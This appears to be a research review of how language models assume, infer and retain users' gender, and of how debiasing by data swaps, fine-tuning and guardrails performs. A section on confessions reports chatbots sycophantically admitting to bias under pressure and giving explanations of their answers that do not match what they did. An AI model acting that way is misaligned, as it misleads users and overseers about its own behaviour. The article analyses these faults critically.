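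Real conversations contain many weak cues about gender. Zaman and Garimella (2026, *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*) collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users described their own demographics and asked Llama 3.3 70B to infer each user's gender from the rest. The model misclassified 165 of the 360 women (46%) as men. Its reported precision implies that it misclassified only about 8% of the men as women.

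Its explanations for choosing a man often cited technical topics such as Linux or finance. Two-thirds of the users were men, and a careful guesser who knew that would also misclassify more women than men, so misclassifying more women doesn't by itself prove a default. The timing suggests one more strongly. The model typically settled on the right answer within the first 5% of men's messages, the smallest portion the researchers tested, but typically needed 20% of women's. A model that started from "male" and changed its answer only after seeing enough evidence would produce this pattern, although early technical questions could too.

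### Models that lean toward women

*Personalization Without Stereotyping* (Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that accept spoken questions and reply in text. In one task, the model had to pick the answer that suited the speaker. Some questions were about health, with answers that depend on sex, and others were about products that differed only in a label, such as "Men's" or "Women's" on a razor.

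To find out what the models would do without hearing a voice, the team gave them only a transcript, which contained no information about the speaker's gender. The models should then have picked the female version about half the time. They picked it 77.9% of the time for health and 58.5% for products. The answers appeared in every possible order, so the models were not just favouring the first option. (The question in the vision study put "male" first, which might have added to its male answers.)

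The lean persisted even when the models could hear the speaker. Men got the male version of a health answer only 31.9% of the time, although the models correctly identified 83.2% of male voices when asked. Ambilduke and colleagues call the lean puzzling and conclude that it comes mostly from the language model inside each system.

The markedness in Meta's word counts might explain it. Writers often specify "women's health" but call men's health just "health". A model that learned this habit could use "he" for an unspecified person and still predict that any explicit label will be female. That would also fit Gemma's and Llama's preference for the word "female", though not OLMo's preference for "male". Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

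Even closely related models can have opposite defaults. *Gender Bias in Instruction-Guided Speech Synthesis Models* (2025) compared versions of a system that generates a voice from a written description. When the description was a "regular person", one small version produced a female voice 76.2% of the time and another 9.0%. For an engineer, the large version produced a female voice 79.6% of the time and one of the small versions 9.8%. The GPT text models that Fulgu and Capraro tested attributed many masculine sentences to schoolgirls.

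A male default in web text alone would not easily explain these reversals. Web text may make models lean toward men in general, but the choice of training data and later training can evidently cancel or reverse that lean.

### How the question changes the answer

The results conflict partly because a model may answer differently when it replies freely than when it must choose a gender. One vision-language model wrote "the person is arranging flowers" about a picture, but answered "male" when it had to guess the person's gender. A forced guess can exaggerate a slight preference, and a free reply can just as easily hide a strong one.

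Models also have to choose a gender in ordinary use, not only in experiments. An image generator has to draw someone, and a chatbot writing in Portuguese or Slovak often has to choose a masculine or feminine ending. In English, a model can call a stranger "they", and it has even less need to choose when it addresses a user. This may be why a male default appears readily in pictures and stories but rarely in small talk. A user's gender starts to matter when the user asks for a bio or a story about themselves, and the three small models differed in which gender they chose in such cases.

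Small changes in wording also matter. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, tested whether models choose different pronouns when a prompt looks like a test of gender bias. They used descriptions of people, such as someone with long hair or a moustache, and varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it gave an instruction or a sentence to complete. For example, a model might have to complete "The word that immediately comes to mind when I hear long hair is", or the same sentence with "gendered pronoun" in place of "word".

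The study covered six open models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Qwen2.5 32B, and four kinds of task. For each pair of prompts, the researchers compared the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they":

shift = ½ × (|change in "he"| + |change in "she"| + |change in "they"|)

A shift of 0 means the wording made no difference, and 1 means all the probability moved to other pronouns. Suppose a model gives "he" 60%, "she" 20% and "they" 20% under one prompt, and 20%, 30% and 50% under the other. "He" loses 40 points, of which "she" gains 10 and "they" gains 30, so the shift is 0.4.

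The average shift was about 0.5 for most of the models. Mentioning gender usually had a larger effect (around 0.6) than adding an instruction, except in Llama 3.1 8B, where it had almost no effect. As prompts looked more like a bias test, "he" consistently became less likely and "they" more likely, while the effect on "she" varied. Only 1.5% of the continuations with "they" later specified the person's gender, so the shift to "they" did not merely delay a gendered reference.

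Asking for a "gendered pronoun" instead of a "word" changes the task as well as its wording, so a large shift is not surprising. But the change should have made "he" and "she" more likely, and the models shifted toward "they" instead. Gao and Kreiss suggest that models have learned how text about gender bias usually reads, and they see no need to assume that a model knows it is being tested. They also found larger shifts when they counted the pronouns a model chose than when they compared probabilities. When they made gender more prominent in the prompts of two existing bias tests, the scores changed and sometimes reversed.

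This makes GPT-5's caution in the study by Panda and colleagues hard to interpret, since a model can decline to guess when asked and still write "he" in passing. The study's prompt openly asked about the author's demographics, and developers have good reason to train models to decline such requests. Potts's conversation, by contrast, was at first about a joke.

### What a test of the joke would look like

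To test Potts's experience fairly, researchers would collect several hundred funny posts by men and women, remove names and profile pictures, and have readers guess whether a man or a woman wrote each one. They would keep only the posts on which readers were evenly divided or had no idea. They would show the model each post once as text and once as an image, each time in a new chat with no stored notes, and ask an ordinary question, such as why it is funny, without mentioning gender. They would then measure how often the replies use "he", "she", "they" or no pronoun for the writer.

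A second version of each post, with one detail changed, would show whether a model defaults to a gender or infers it from cues. If replies use "he" for both a neutral post and one that mentions a beard, but "she" for one that mentions a dress, the model has a male default that a cue can override. If the neutral post gets "they", the model is inferring gender from the details. Asking the same model directly who wrote the post would then show how far its answers differ from the pronouns it used unprompted.

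No one seems to have published such a test on the leading models of 2026. An April 2026 study, *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, used jokes to test versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but it gave the models the speaker's identity, so they didn't have to guess it.

Sample size may be one obstacle. Researchers would need about 200 replies that give the writer a gender to distinguish a model that writes "he" 60% of the time from one that is evenly balanced. If only one reply in fifty gives the writer a gender, which is roughly the highest rate consistent with the results of *ProText*, they would need about 10,000 replies from each model, and more if replies to the same post tend to assume the same gender.

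## Why a stated gender does not always hold

A model may hold to a wrong guess about who wrote a joke even after a user corrects it. The correction doesn't retrain the model and only adds text to the context. When Sarah Potts objected, ChatGPT processed the image of the post and its own first reply again, followed by her objection, before it answered.

Under Bayes' rule, a user's statement about her own gender should outweigh a handful of contrary cues, so sound inference can't explain why models sometimes don't keep to the stated gender. Researchers have directly measured how contrary cues affect a stated gender, but most of what they know about corrections comes from conversations about arithmetic, code and video clips, and applies to gender only by analogy.

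### How an early statement loses weight

A language model draws on earlier text through a mechanism called attention. For each token it processes, it gives the tokens so far scores for relevance, s₁ to sₙ, and converts the scores into weights:

weight of token i = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

The attention weights add up to 1, so every new token leaves slightly less for the rest. Suppose the word "woman" in a user's first message gets 1,000 times the weight of any other token.

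| Other tokens in the context | Weight of "woman" |
|---|---|
| 100 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 9% |
| 100,000 | 1% |

Real models can do better than this because they run many such calculations side by side, and some can score a relevant word far higher. Neplenbroek and colleagues review tests with long texts and report that recent models retrieve single facts very well but still struggle with simple reasoning about them. They also cite a study in which accuracy fell as more messages separated a fact from the question about it. Users seldom ask about their own gender directly. When someone asks what to wear to a wedding, for example, the model has to connect the request with something they said earlier.

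The position of the statement may matter too. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, in which a user revealed a task piece by piece. The models' answers depended too much on the first and last messages and too little on those in between. If the same is true of gender, a model is more likely to take account of a user's gender when she states it in her first message. A correction would have a similar advantage while it is the latest message, but would lose it as the conversation goes on.

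### After "Hello, I'm a woman"

Neplenbroek and colleagues simulated conversations that were too short for length to have much effect. Each began with a template such as "Hello, I'm {}", filled in with "a woman", "an uncle" or "a non-binary person". Six rounds of small talk followed, and the software cut off each of the model's replies at 100 tokens.

After neutral talk, the probes still correctly identified the stated gender in 94% of conversations with Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma did worse on surprisal. Right after the introduction, the stated gender was always the most likely word to complete "I think the gender of this user is", but six rounds later this was true in only 69% of conversations.

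That 69% is an average of three very different results. The table shows the share of neutral conversations in which the stated gender was still the most likely word at the end. These shares were calculated from figures in the study's appendix.

| Model | Women | Men | Non-binary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 99.6% | 8.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 65.2% | 66.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 99.6% | 99.6% | 72.0% |

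Nearly all of Gemma's loss came from conversations with non-binary users, where "female" became the most likely word 92% of the time. But Gemma still retained the stated gender. A probe still identified the user as non-binary in 85% of these conversations, and Gemma's replies to indirect requests, such as writing a bio with pronouns, mentioned only the stated gender about as often as they did for men. The surprisal figure may be so low because "non-binary" is much rarer in text than "female".

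A user's stated gender therefore has to overcome habits from pretraining as well as the rest of the conversation. *MISGENDERED* tested older models on people described in a text, not on users, and found the same difficulty when the models were told which pronouns a person used. Three models with 6 to 7 billion parameters chose the correct neopronouns, which are newer alternatives to "he", "she" and "they", only 7 to 17% of the time. The paper suggests that neopronouns were too rare in the training text and that the models had memorized which pronouns go with which names. Including a few examples of correct use in the prompt helped somewhat.

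OLMo's probe did worst in neutral talk, where 44% of its readings were correct. It was right for 81% of men but only 9% of women. Since "female" was still OLMo's most likely word for almost all of those women, the probe may work badly on text unlike the short introductions used to train it.

The harder test used topics associated with a different gender from the one the user had stated. The next table shows the probes' final readings and which gender the models mentioned when a reply to an indirect request mentioned only one.

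| Model | User and topics | Probe: stated gender | Probe: gender of the topics | Replies: stated gender | Replies: gender of the topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Woman, male topics | 69.0% | 29.4% | 41.4% | 7.8% |
| Gemma | Man, female topics | 55.8% | 41.4% | 46.4% | 8.6% |
| Llama | Woman, male topics | 55.0% | 38.6% | 54.2% | 6.1% |
| Llama | Man, female topics | 60.6% | 28.6% | 63.3% | 3.4% |
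| OLMo | Woman, male topics | 1.9% | 6.4% | 26.2% | 17.8% |
| OLMo | Man, female topics | 42.2% | 0.0% | 32.2% | 6.3% |

Stating a gender helped with Gemma. When users talked about female topics, a probe of the model classified 93% of those who had stated no gender as female, but only 41% of those who had said they were men. Even so, topics associated with a different gender from the stated one made Gemma mention the wrong gender more often in every combination, by 7.8 to 20.3 percentage points compared with neutral topics. The results were worst for non-binary users, as 26.3% of the replies mentioned only women when these users talked about female topics.

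Llama's probe predicted "male" for 38.6% of the women who talked about male topics. Yet when these same users asked "What is my gender?", Llama answered correctly 97.6% of the time, so it could still retrieve their stated gender when asked directly. If a user asks a chatbot whether it remembers her gender, she may therefore get a reassuring answer but learn little from it about the advice that follows.

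After male topics, Llama's probe also classified 39% of users who had said they were women as male, compared with only 11% of users who had said nothing about their gender. This is odd, because evidence that someone is a woman should never make "male" more likely. Perhaps any mention of gender moves the internal representation away from "no information", and the topics then influence whether it moves toward "male" or "female". The probe may also have learned to recognize sentences that begin "I'm a …" rather than gender alone.

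OLMo's figures for women look like a different kind of failure. It mentioned only men in 17.8% of its replies to women who talked about male topics and 18.0% of its replies to women who talked about neutral ones, so the topics made no difference. When users stated no gender, the figure was 20.9%. Telling OLMo "I'm a woman" raised the share of replies that mentioned only women from 9% to 34%, but hardly affected the share that mentioned only men. Since there were five indirect requests, a rate of just under a fifth could come mostly from one of them, such as the request for a third-person story about the user's favourite hobby. OLMo may default to men for that kind of request even when the user has said she is a woman.

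In all these conversations, the user stated a gender first and contrary cues came later. The experiment therefore tests whether a model keeps to a gender stated at the start, but not whether it keeps to a correction made after it has guessed wrong, which is the problem Potts and many other users face.

### The model's own words

A model tends to continue a text consistently, and in a conversation that text includes its own replies. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) tested this effect in models navigating a maze. Some started with a context containing efficient moves (left, left, up, up), and others with one containing back-and-forth moves (right, left, right, left). The second group explored less efficiently. The paper attributes this to models treating their earlier actions as examples to imitate, whether or not those actions were good.

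*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) also found that errors, invented facts and quirks of style spread from one reply to later ones in real conversations with four models. Chen, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o in *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) to compare the final replies of small open models with the replies just before them. The two were usually very similar, to about the same degree whether the final answer was right or wrong. GPT-4o also attributed 70 to 90% of the wrong final answers to earlier replies, although that figure depends on how GPT-4o classified the cause of each error.

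How firmly the earlier reply assumed a gender probably matters. In *The Cost of Conversation*, Suresh, Sonale and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models questions about videos, with the clues either all together or one message at a time. GPT-5.4 kept its full score when the clues came in a single list, but only 82% of it when they came one by one, so the problem is not limited to older models.

The team then replaced the models' earlier replies with its own text and compared the effects with those of a reply that just said "Noted." Vague reasoning that named no answer did not significantly lower accuracy. A definite wrong answer lowered it by 25 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and by 6 points for GPT-4.1, though the GPT-4.1 result was not quite statistically significant. By analogy, a reply that uses "he" for the writer of a joke should be harder to undo than one that uses "the writer".

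In Potts's conversation, the image of the post stayed in the context, so the model could have used it again. Another experiment by Suresh and colleagues suggests why that might not have helped. They greyed out either the video frames that contained the relevant evidence or an equal number of other frames. When Qwen3-VL-8B got the whole question at once, greying out the evidence lowered its score by 20 points more than greying out the other frames. In a conversation the difference was only 3 points, but it rose to 21 when the researchers deleted the model's earlier replies. Once the model had answered, its later answers depended much less on what the video showed.

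Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, describe an extreme form of the problem. Their assistant keeps a record of what it has concluded from each exchange, and considers only options that fit every conclusion. Formally, after i exchanges, the remaining options are

{x : c₁(x) = 1, c₂(x) = 1, …, cᵢ(x) = 1}

where cⱼ(x) is 1 if option x fits the assistant's reading of exchange j, and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a user wants a flight no earlier than 6 p.m. and the assistant records "before 6 p.m." The right flight has now dropped out, and no later remark about price or seats can bring it back. The assistant has to find the faulty conclusion and withdraw it. An ordinary chatbot has no such explicit record and never gives "woman" a probability of exactly zero, but a model that treats a writer's gender as settled may behave in much the same way.

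A model's tendency to stay consistent with its earlier replies can also help the user. When Suresh and colleagues put the right answer in those replies, accuracy rose from 45% to 93% for Qwen3-VL-8B, but only from 48% to 59% for GPT-4.1. After correcting a chatbot, a user may therefore benefit from having it write a sentence that uses the right gender, since that sentence becomes part of its earlier replies. Nobody seems to have tested this with gender.

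### When the user corrects a mistake

In the study by Laban and colleagues, simulated users supplied the details of a task piece by piece and never told a model that it was wrong. Models including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 39% lower on average than when they got the whole task at once. The models tended to fill gaps with assumptions, answer too early and then rely on that answer. Much of the loss came from inconsistency, with the best and worst attempts at the same task about 50 points apart. Lowering the temperature did little to help, because a single different token early on can change the rest of the conversation, just as the word "himself" can change the rest of a story about a hunter.

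Later work has moved closer to real corrections. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) had users revise what they wanted partway through a conversation, and performance dropped substantially across model families. But those users had changed their minds, whereas a user who corrects a model about her gender is telling it that its assumption was wrong from the start.

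Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested actual corrections by having the user pose a maths problem with some wrong numbers, then correct them one by one. Four small models solved 59 to 81% of the corrected problems. The user had made the original mistake, so the models didn't have to abandon a guess of their own.

Another test by Suresh and colleagues is the closest parallel to a misgendered user correcting a model. The user told the model that its earlier answer was wrong and asked it to revise the answer using all the clues. Accuracy rose by 11 points for InternVL3.5-8B and by 3 to 6 points for GPT-4.1, depending on when the corrections came, but hardly rose for LLaVA-Video-7B. Deleting the model's own replies helped the first two models about as much as correcting them, and didn't require anyone to know which replies were wrong. It also raised LLaVA-Video-7B's accuracy by 22 points. Telling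 Qwen3-VL-8B to ignore its earlier answers didn't help.

A correction about gender should be easier to use than a correction about a video, because "I'm a woman" gives the right answer as well as rejecting the wrong one. But a video question ends with one answer, while a user's gender can affect every later reply, including replies on subjects where nobody would think to check for gender assumptions.

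*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu et al., 2026) argues that the root cause of these failures is a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than a lack of ability. Something similar could apply to gender. A user who opens with "Hi, I'm a woman" may want advice for women, or may only be introducing herself, so a model that gives her neutral advice has not obviously made a mistake. This ambiguity can explain many of the replies in which Gemma and OLMo mentioned no gender, but not replies to a woman that mention only men.

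Some of the best-known examples of users failing to correct a chatbot involve the gender of people in a sentence rather than the gender of the user. In April 2023, screenshots circulated on Twitter in which ChatGPT answered questions about the sentence "The doctor yelled at the nurse because she was late." Either person could have been late, but ChatGPT answered that it was the nurse. With "he" in place of "she", it answered that it was the doctor. Users tried to correct it by pointing out that the doctor could be a woman. In one exchange, its answer suggested that a man could be pregnant rather than that the doctor could be a woman. In another, its answer described the sentence as ambiguous, but then changed "she" to "he" when referring to the doctor.

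Screenshots like these are easy to select, but the models showed the same tendency on WinoBias, a standard set of similar sentences. GPT-3.5 got 34% of questions wrong when the right answer went against a stereotype, and 12% when it agreed with one. GPT-4 did better on both, at 26% and 8%, but the ratio of the first error rate to the second was slightly higher (3.2, up from 2.8). The researchers who ran the test thought the whole set was probably in the models' training data, which would make the errors more surprising. Both models are now several generations old, and these scores can't show how 2026 models respond when a user corrects them.

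Testing the effect of a wrong guess directly would not be difficult. Researchers could have a model guess a user's gender wrongly, let the user correct it, and compare its later replies with its replies to a user who stated the same gender at the start. Any difference would reflect the wrong guess rather than later cues or the length of the conversation.

### Starting a new conversation

A new conversation removes the model's wrong guess from the context. Laban and colleagues recommend starting one when an exchange has gone badly, and repeating all the important information in the first message. In their tests, restating everything at the end of the old conversation raised GPT-4o's score from 59% to 77%, compared with 91% when a single message listed all the information. The earlier replies, or something else about the long exchange, still reduced the model's performance after the restatement.

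Starting a new conversation also discards everything the user got right. In a test by Morosini and colleagues with dialogues about bookings, starting over took 3.2 further exchanges on average to reach the right result, compared with 2.6 for a method that found and repaired the faulty conclusion. Starting over is usually a better trade-off for gender, because the user can restate it in one short sentence.

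A new conversation does not include the user's earlier statement of their gender unless the user repeats it or a memory feature has stored it. A stored note such as "the user is a woman" is also text in the context, so topics associated with men should be able to interfere with it in the same way they interfere with a user's introduction.

The note can also be missing or wrong. Software that decides what to save may record the user's interest in hunting but not her gender, which would carry a misleading cue into every new conversation. It may also save the model's guess as if the user had stated it, or save a detail from pasted text, like the job advertisement that misled Monteiro and colleagues' tool. These errors are harder to notice than errors in an open conversation because the exchange that caused them is no longer in view. If a product lets users read and edit its notes, checking them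 is more informative than asking the chatbot what it assumes.

Developers may shorten the context within a single conversation too. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* found that keeping only the latest exchange often preserved the quality of replies while using about an eighth of the text. One reason is that 36% of users' follow-up messages made sense on their own. But if a woman had stated her gender six messages earlier, this would remove her statement, and the loss would hardly change an average quality score. Removing only the model's replies would be better for her, because it would delete the wrong "he" and keep her correction.

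### What a confession is worth

When Potts kept pressing, ChatGPT "confessed" to sexism. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with its user. Ratings can encourage it, because people often like answers that agree with them.

The context may explain why the model first resisted a correction and later gave in to an accusation, although these look like opposite faults. At first the context contained the model's own reading of the post and a single objection. Later it contained a series of objections and accusations, which an apology is likely to follow. Once the model has apologized, its tendency to stay consistent with its own words makes further admissions more likely, and these can become more detailed without being any better informed.

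The context also contains the word "he" but no record of why the model wrote it. When a user asks for the reason, the model produces an explanation that fits the conversation, so in a conversation about sexism it may cite sexism even if that was not the cause. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite research in which models adapted their answers to a user's apparent identity but did not report this when asked, and gave other explanations that did not match what they had done. A model's explanation is therefore not reliable evidence of whether bias affected its answer.

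Models are also poor at finding their own mistakes. When Morosini and colleagues asked a model to find where it had gone wrong in a failed conversation, it did substantially worse than their statistical method. It should be even harder for a model to identify which part of its training led to a pronoun, because that evidence, unlike a misreading, is not in the text of the conversation.

A model's confession of bias would be informative if models confessed more often when a stereotype had caused the mistake than when something else had. If a model under pressure confesses nine times out of ten in both cases, its confession gives no reason to prefer either explanation. Researchers could check this by accusing models of bias when they know there was none, such as after a reply that used "he" for a writer who had said he was a man. If the models apologized there too, their apologies would be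 evidence only that they tend to agree with accusations.

A model's apology doesn't show that the correction has worked. In 2023, ChatGPT could write that a doctor might be a woman and still call her "he" in the same answer. A better check is to request something that depends on the user's gender without mentioning gender in the request, such as a short story about the user or a summary of the post and its writer.

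## What changing the data, the training or the instructions can remove

Developers can try to debias a model for all its users by editing the text it learns from, training it further or adding instructions to its context. A user can correct only a single conversation. The developers' aim may be to stop the model from assigning a gender that nobody has stated, or to make it use the right gender once somebody has. Progress on one aim may not help with the other, and can even set it back. For example, a model that called everyone "they" would never assign an unstated gender, but it would use the wrong pronoun for every woman who had asked for "she".

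In a rewriting experiment with *ProText*, Kotek and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash no instruction about neutral wording, so the results reflect whatever the developers had already done. When the original text used "he" or "she", the models misgendered the person in fewer than 5% of rewrites. When it used "they" or no pronoun, the models often added a gender, usually the stereotypical one. One text used "they" for a Mrs. Thompson, and GPT-4o changed it to "she" everywhere except inside a quotation. In another text, the writer looked forward to calling Kelsey "my wife", and Gemini's version made the writer a man.

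These errors were most common with titles and family terms and least common with occupations. Most existing tests of gender bias use occupations, so Kotek and colleagues suspect that developers have reduced the bias those tests measure without reducing it elsewhere.

The models also removed genders stated in the text. One writer asking for a florist's number wrote "his card", and Gemini's version called the florist "they". The models did this only when the person's gender went against the stereotype for the job or the job had no strong stereotype, so even the use of neutral wording can depend on stereotypes.

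### One sentence through the swap

Developers who edit training text can filter out stereotyped sentences, or rebalance the text so that it mentions women as often as men. A common way to rebalance is counterfactual data augmentation, in which software copies a sentence and swaps its gendered words. Take this sentence:

He rebuilt the engine in his garage, then had a beer with Mike.

The software adds a second version:

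She rebuilt the engine in her garage, then had a beer with Mike.

If it does this throughout the text, "she" will follow "engine" as often as "he" does, and a model trained on the result will be less likely to write "he" about a mechanic. But the engine, the garage and the beer still occur together in the new sentence. The name Mike also remains, unless the software swaps names too, and so does the short, declarative style, which *It's How You Ask* associates with men.

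A chatbot's user would probably write a sentence like "I rebuilt the engine in my garage". Software that swaps gendered words in training data leaves such sentences unchanged because they contain no gendered words. A model can still learn from them that people who rebuild engines also mention beer and friends called Mike. If any text connects those things with men through words that aren't on the software's list, the model can infer that the user is a man.

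The direction of the swap also matters. Suppose a collection has 100 sentences about engineers, 80 with "he" and 20 with "she", and 100 about nurses with the proportions reversed. A developer who wants more women in the text might copy only the sentences about men and change the gender in the copies.

| Sentences about | Share with "she" at first | After copying only "he" sentences | After copying both |
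|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 20% | 56% | 50% |
| Nurses | 80% | 83% | 50% |

Adding copies of sentences about men with the gender changed to female corrects the imbalance for engineers but slightly strengthens the stereotype about nurses. Adding copies in both directions balances each job but doubles the training text.

Swapping gender is harder in real sentences than in examples. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) worked with a collection in which words for women made up 28% of the gendered words, a gap of 22 percentage points from half. They filtered out about 13,000 strongly stereotyped sentences, then made female versions of sentences about men. Swapping words from a list reduced the gap to 12 points, but one person who checked 100 sentences found that the software had handled only 40% correctly. A version that used a language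 model to check grammar and facts got 77% right and reduced the gap to 8 points, although it changed fewer than half as many sentences.

### From balanced text to a less biased model

Pretraining a large model on edited text is too expensive for most researchers, so they usually fine-tune an existing model, training it further on a much smaller collection of edited text. Görge and colleagues did this with Qwen3-0.6B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. They also fine-tuned each model on a similar amount of unedited text, a control that most earlier studies lacked.

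In the test, the models completed sentences such as "The nurse is a …" 100 times for each of 20 occupations. The table shows the largest model's results, with the study's scores converted into the share of gendered completions that were female. The last column is accuracy on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Female, for jobs stereotyped as female | Female, for jobs stereotyped as male | HellaSwag |
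|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 71% | 21% | 60.0% |
| Fine-tuned on unedited text | 60% | 20% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned after the simple swap | 85% | 64% | 54.0% |
| Fine-tuned after the checked swap | 74% | 47% | 54.6% |

The checked swap nearly balanced the genders for jobs stereotyped as male, while unedited text didn't improve their balance, so the editing had an effect. For jobs stereotyped as female, the unedited text did better. Görge and colleagues attribute this to the one-way swap, and the arithmetic above shows why it would have this result. The simple swap made even the stereotypically male jobs mostly female.

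The model lost about 6 points on HellaSwag whether it was fine-tuned on swapped or unedited text, so the loss came from the extra training rather than the swap. Much of the apparent debiasing also came from the extra training. On RedditBias, a standard test where 0 is ideal, the released model scored −4.75. Fine-tuning on unedited text brought the score to −1.16, closer to 0 than either swapped version (−1.41 and −1.55). Without the unedited-text control, the swap would have appeared to cause both the HellaSwag loss and the RedditBias improvement.

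The collection contained 18.7 million tokens, which is tiny compared with these models' pretraining data. Swapping words throughout pretraining might therefore work much better, but this experiment can't show whether it would.

### Whether the gains carry over

Even a real improvement on one test may not extend to other tasks. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes intrinsic bias, which is in a model's associations and probabilities, from extrinsic bias, which appears when someone uses the model for a task. Görge and colleagues cite earlier work in which reducing intrinsic bias had no effect on extrinsic bias or made it worse.

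The clearest test of this used models that take speech as input. In *Do Bias Benchmarks Generalise?*, Bokkahalli Satish, Henter and Székely (2025) fine-tuned three of them (Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct, LTU-AS and LLaMA-Omni) to answer multiple-choice questions about gender in a chosen way. In one set of questions, a nurse and a doctor are on the phone "because he was late", and the model must say who was late. In the other, a speaker says something like "I walked into my kitchen", and the model picks what comes next. For a woman's voice, the stereotypical continuation is getting dinner to the table and the anti-stereotypical one is taking a beer from the fridge.

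The researchers trained some versions always to choose the anti-stereotypical answer, but in Qwen2-Audio the effect mostly did not carry over from one kind of question to another. After training on the continuation questions, the model chose that answer for 99% of new ones in a woman's voice. After training on the questions about doctors and nurses instead, it did so for only 41%, about the same as before any training (43%). For men's voices, the same training raised the figure only from 50% to 59%.

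Researchers trained LLaMA-Omni to answer "can't be determined" about the doctor and the nurse. On the continuation questions, which had no such option, it then answered "none of the above" more than 70% of the time, despite instructions to choose one of the three continuations. Counting only stereotypical answers would show a large improvement, even though the model had mostly stopped doing the task.

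Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues also asked for longer replies, including career advice and a bedtime story about the speaker. Training on the multiple-choice questions shifted some qualities of these replies, such as the status of the jobs suggested, in the intended direction, and others, such as the amount of emotional reassurance, in unintended directions. With only 20 voices per task, the study could easily have missed small effects. Still, the results are no reason to expect a model with a perfect score on a bias test to give men and women the same salary advice.

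*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on swapped text worked well for some datasets and categories of bias but generalized poorly to others. The paper's own method, which trains a model to unlearn stereotypes, also reduced bias in question answering for the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Some transfer is therefore possible, at least between similar tests.

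The effect of debiasing also varies by language. *Multiple-Debias* (2026) tested two older multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, and found that debiasing with several languages together reduced gender bias more than debiasing with one. The gains were uneven, and one of its methods did not work consistently in every language. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, gave a personality questionnaire to six current model families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, in English, Korean, Chinese and Japanese. The models' gender stereotyping varied about 2.5 times as widely as that of people across 48 countries. In Korean, one model built mainly for English showed five times as much stereotyping as local people did, even when the prompt stated that the candidate already had the job.

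Choi and colleagues conclude that no single debiasing method is likely to work equally well across languages. They didn't test any, but a developer who checked the model they studied only in English would have missed its worst results.

### Telling the model to use neutral wording

Developers can add an instruction to the model's context without any training. *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* (March 2025) describes the largest test of this. A team mostly from Microsoft wrote separate instructions, which they call guardrails, for 42 languages and dialects. They started from the company's style guides and asked ten native speakers of each language how much they agreed with the advice.

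Average agreement was 4.2 out of 5, but only 3.7 for German. Speakers disagreed about the asterisk in forms like *Kolleg\*innen* ("colleagues" of any gender), which some want but the official spelling council has not accepted. The final German guardrail recommends neutral nouns such as *Personen* and allows the asterisk only if the user has already used it. A Croatian speaker compared the effort to putting a jet engine on a Harley-Davidson. Russian speakers said that the masculine plural commonly serves as the neutral form and that a plural pronoun for one person sounds very unnatural. The choice of neutral wording in these languages therefore depends partly on which speakers the developer trusts.

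The team tested the guardrails by having GPT-4o summarize invented meetings where some participants' genders were clear and others' were not. Three native speakers per language rated the summaries in 27 of the languages.

| | Without guardrails | With guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries that assume an unstated gender | 70% | 24% |
| Summaries that get a known gender wrong | 26% | 14% |
| Quality, from 0 to 2 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

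Guessing fell by about two thirds, with declines in 96% of the languages. Mistakes about known genders fell by just under half, with declines in only 54% of the languages, and became slightly more common in Spanish, Hungarian, Russian and Ukrainian. Any one of those rises may be chance, because with only 20 meetings per language, a single summary changes a language's rate by 5 points. The overall difference between the two errors is less likely to be chance. It also makes sense, because an instruction to write *Personen* applies when someone's gender is unknown, but does little to help the model keep track of which speaker is the woman.

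A team that relied on automatic checks might not have noticed that the summaries had got worse in four languages, because GPT-4o's ratings showed improvement in all four. Those ratings agreed moderately with people's ratings of assumptions (a Cohen's kappa of 0.42) but hardly at all with their ratings of mistakes (0.14).

These are the largest reductions in guessing that any of the three approaches has produced, and they did not lower quality. Guardrails may work partly because they mention gender, which by itself made "they" more likely in Gao and Kreiss's experiments. But the test involved one model from 2024, and each summary was a single reply about people other than the user. In a long chat, the instruction would have to compete with a growing amount of other text, as a user's stated gender does.

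Some developers may prefer to tell the model to ignore gender. That could remove bias from a salary recommendation, which shouldn't depend on the user's gender, but it could also cause grammatical mistakes in Portuguese, where a model writing to a woman needs her gender to choose the right word endings.

### What OpenAI's rules ask of a model

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's published account of how its models should behave, treats fairness as a rule that neither developers nor users can override. It tells the model to consider relevant context and ignore irrelevant details. In its example, a user asks the model to score a proof of the Pythagorean theorem by a student called Mike, then the same proof by Maria. The model breaks the rule if it gives Mike 5 and Maria 4.5.

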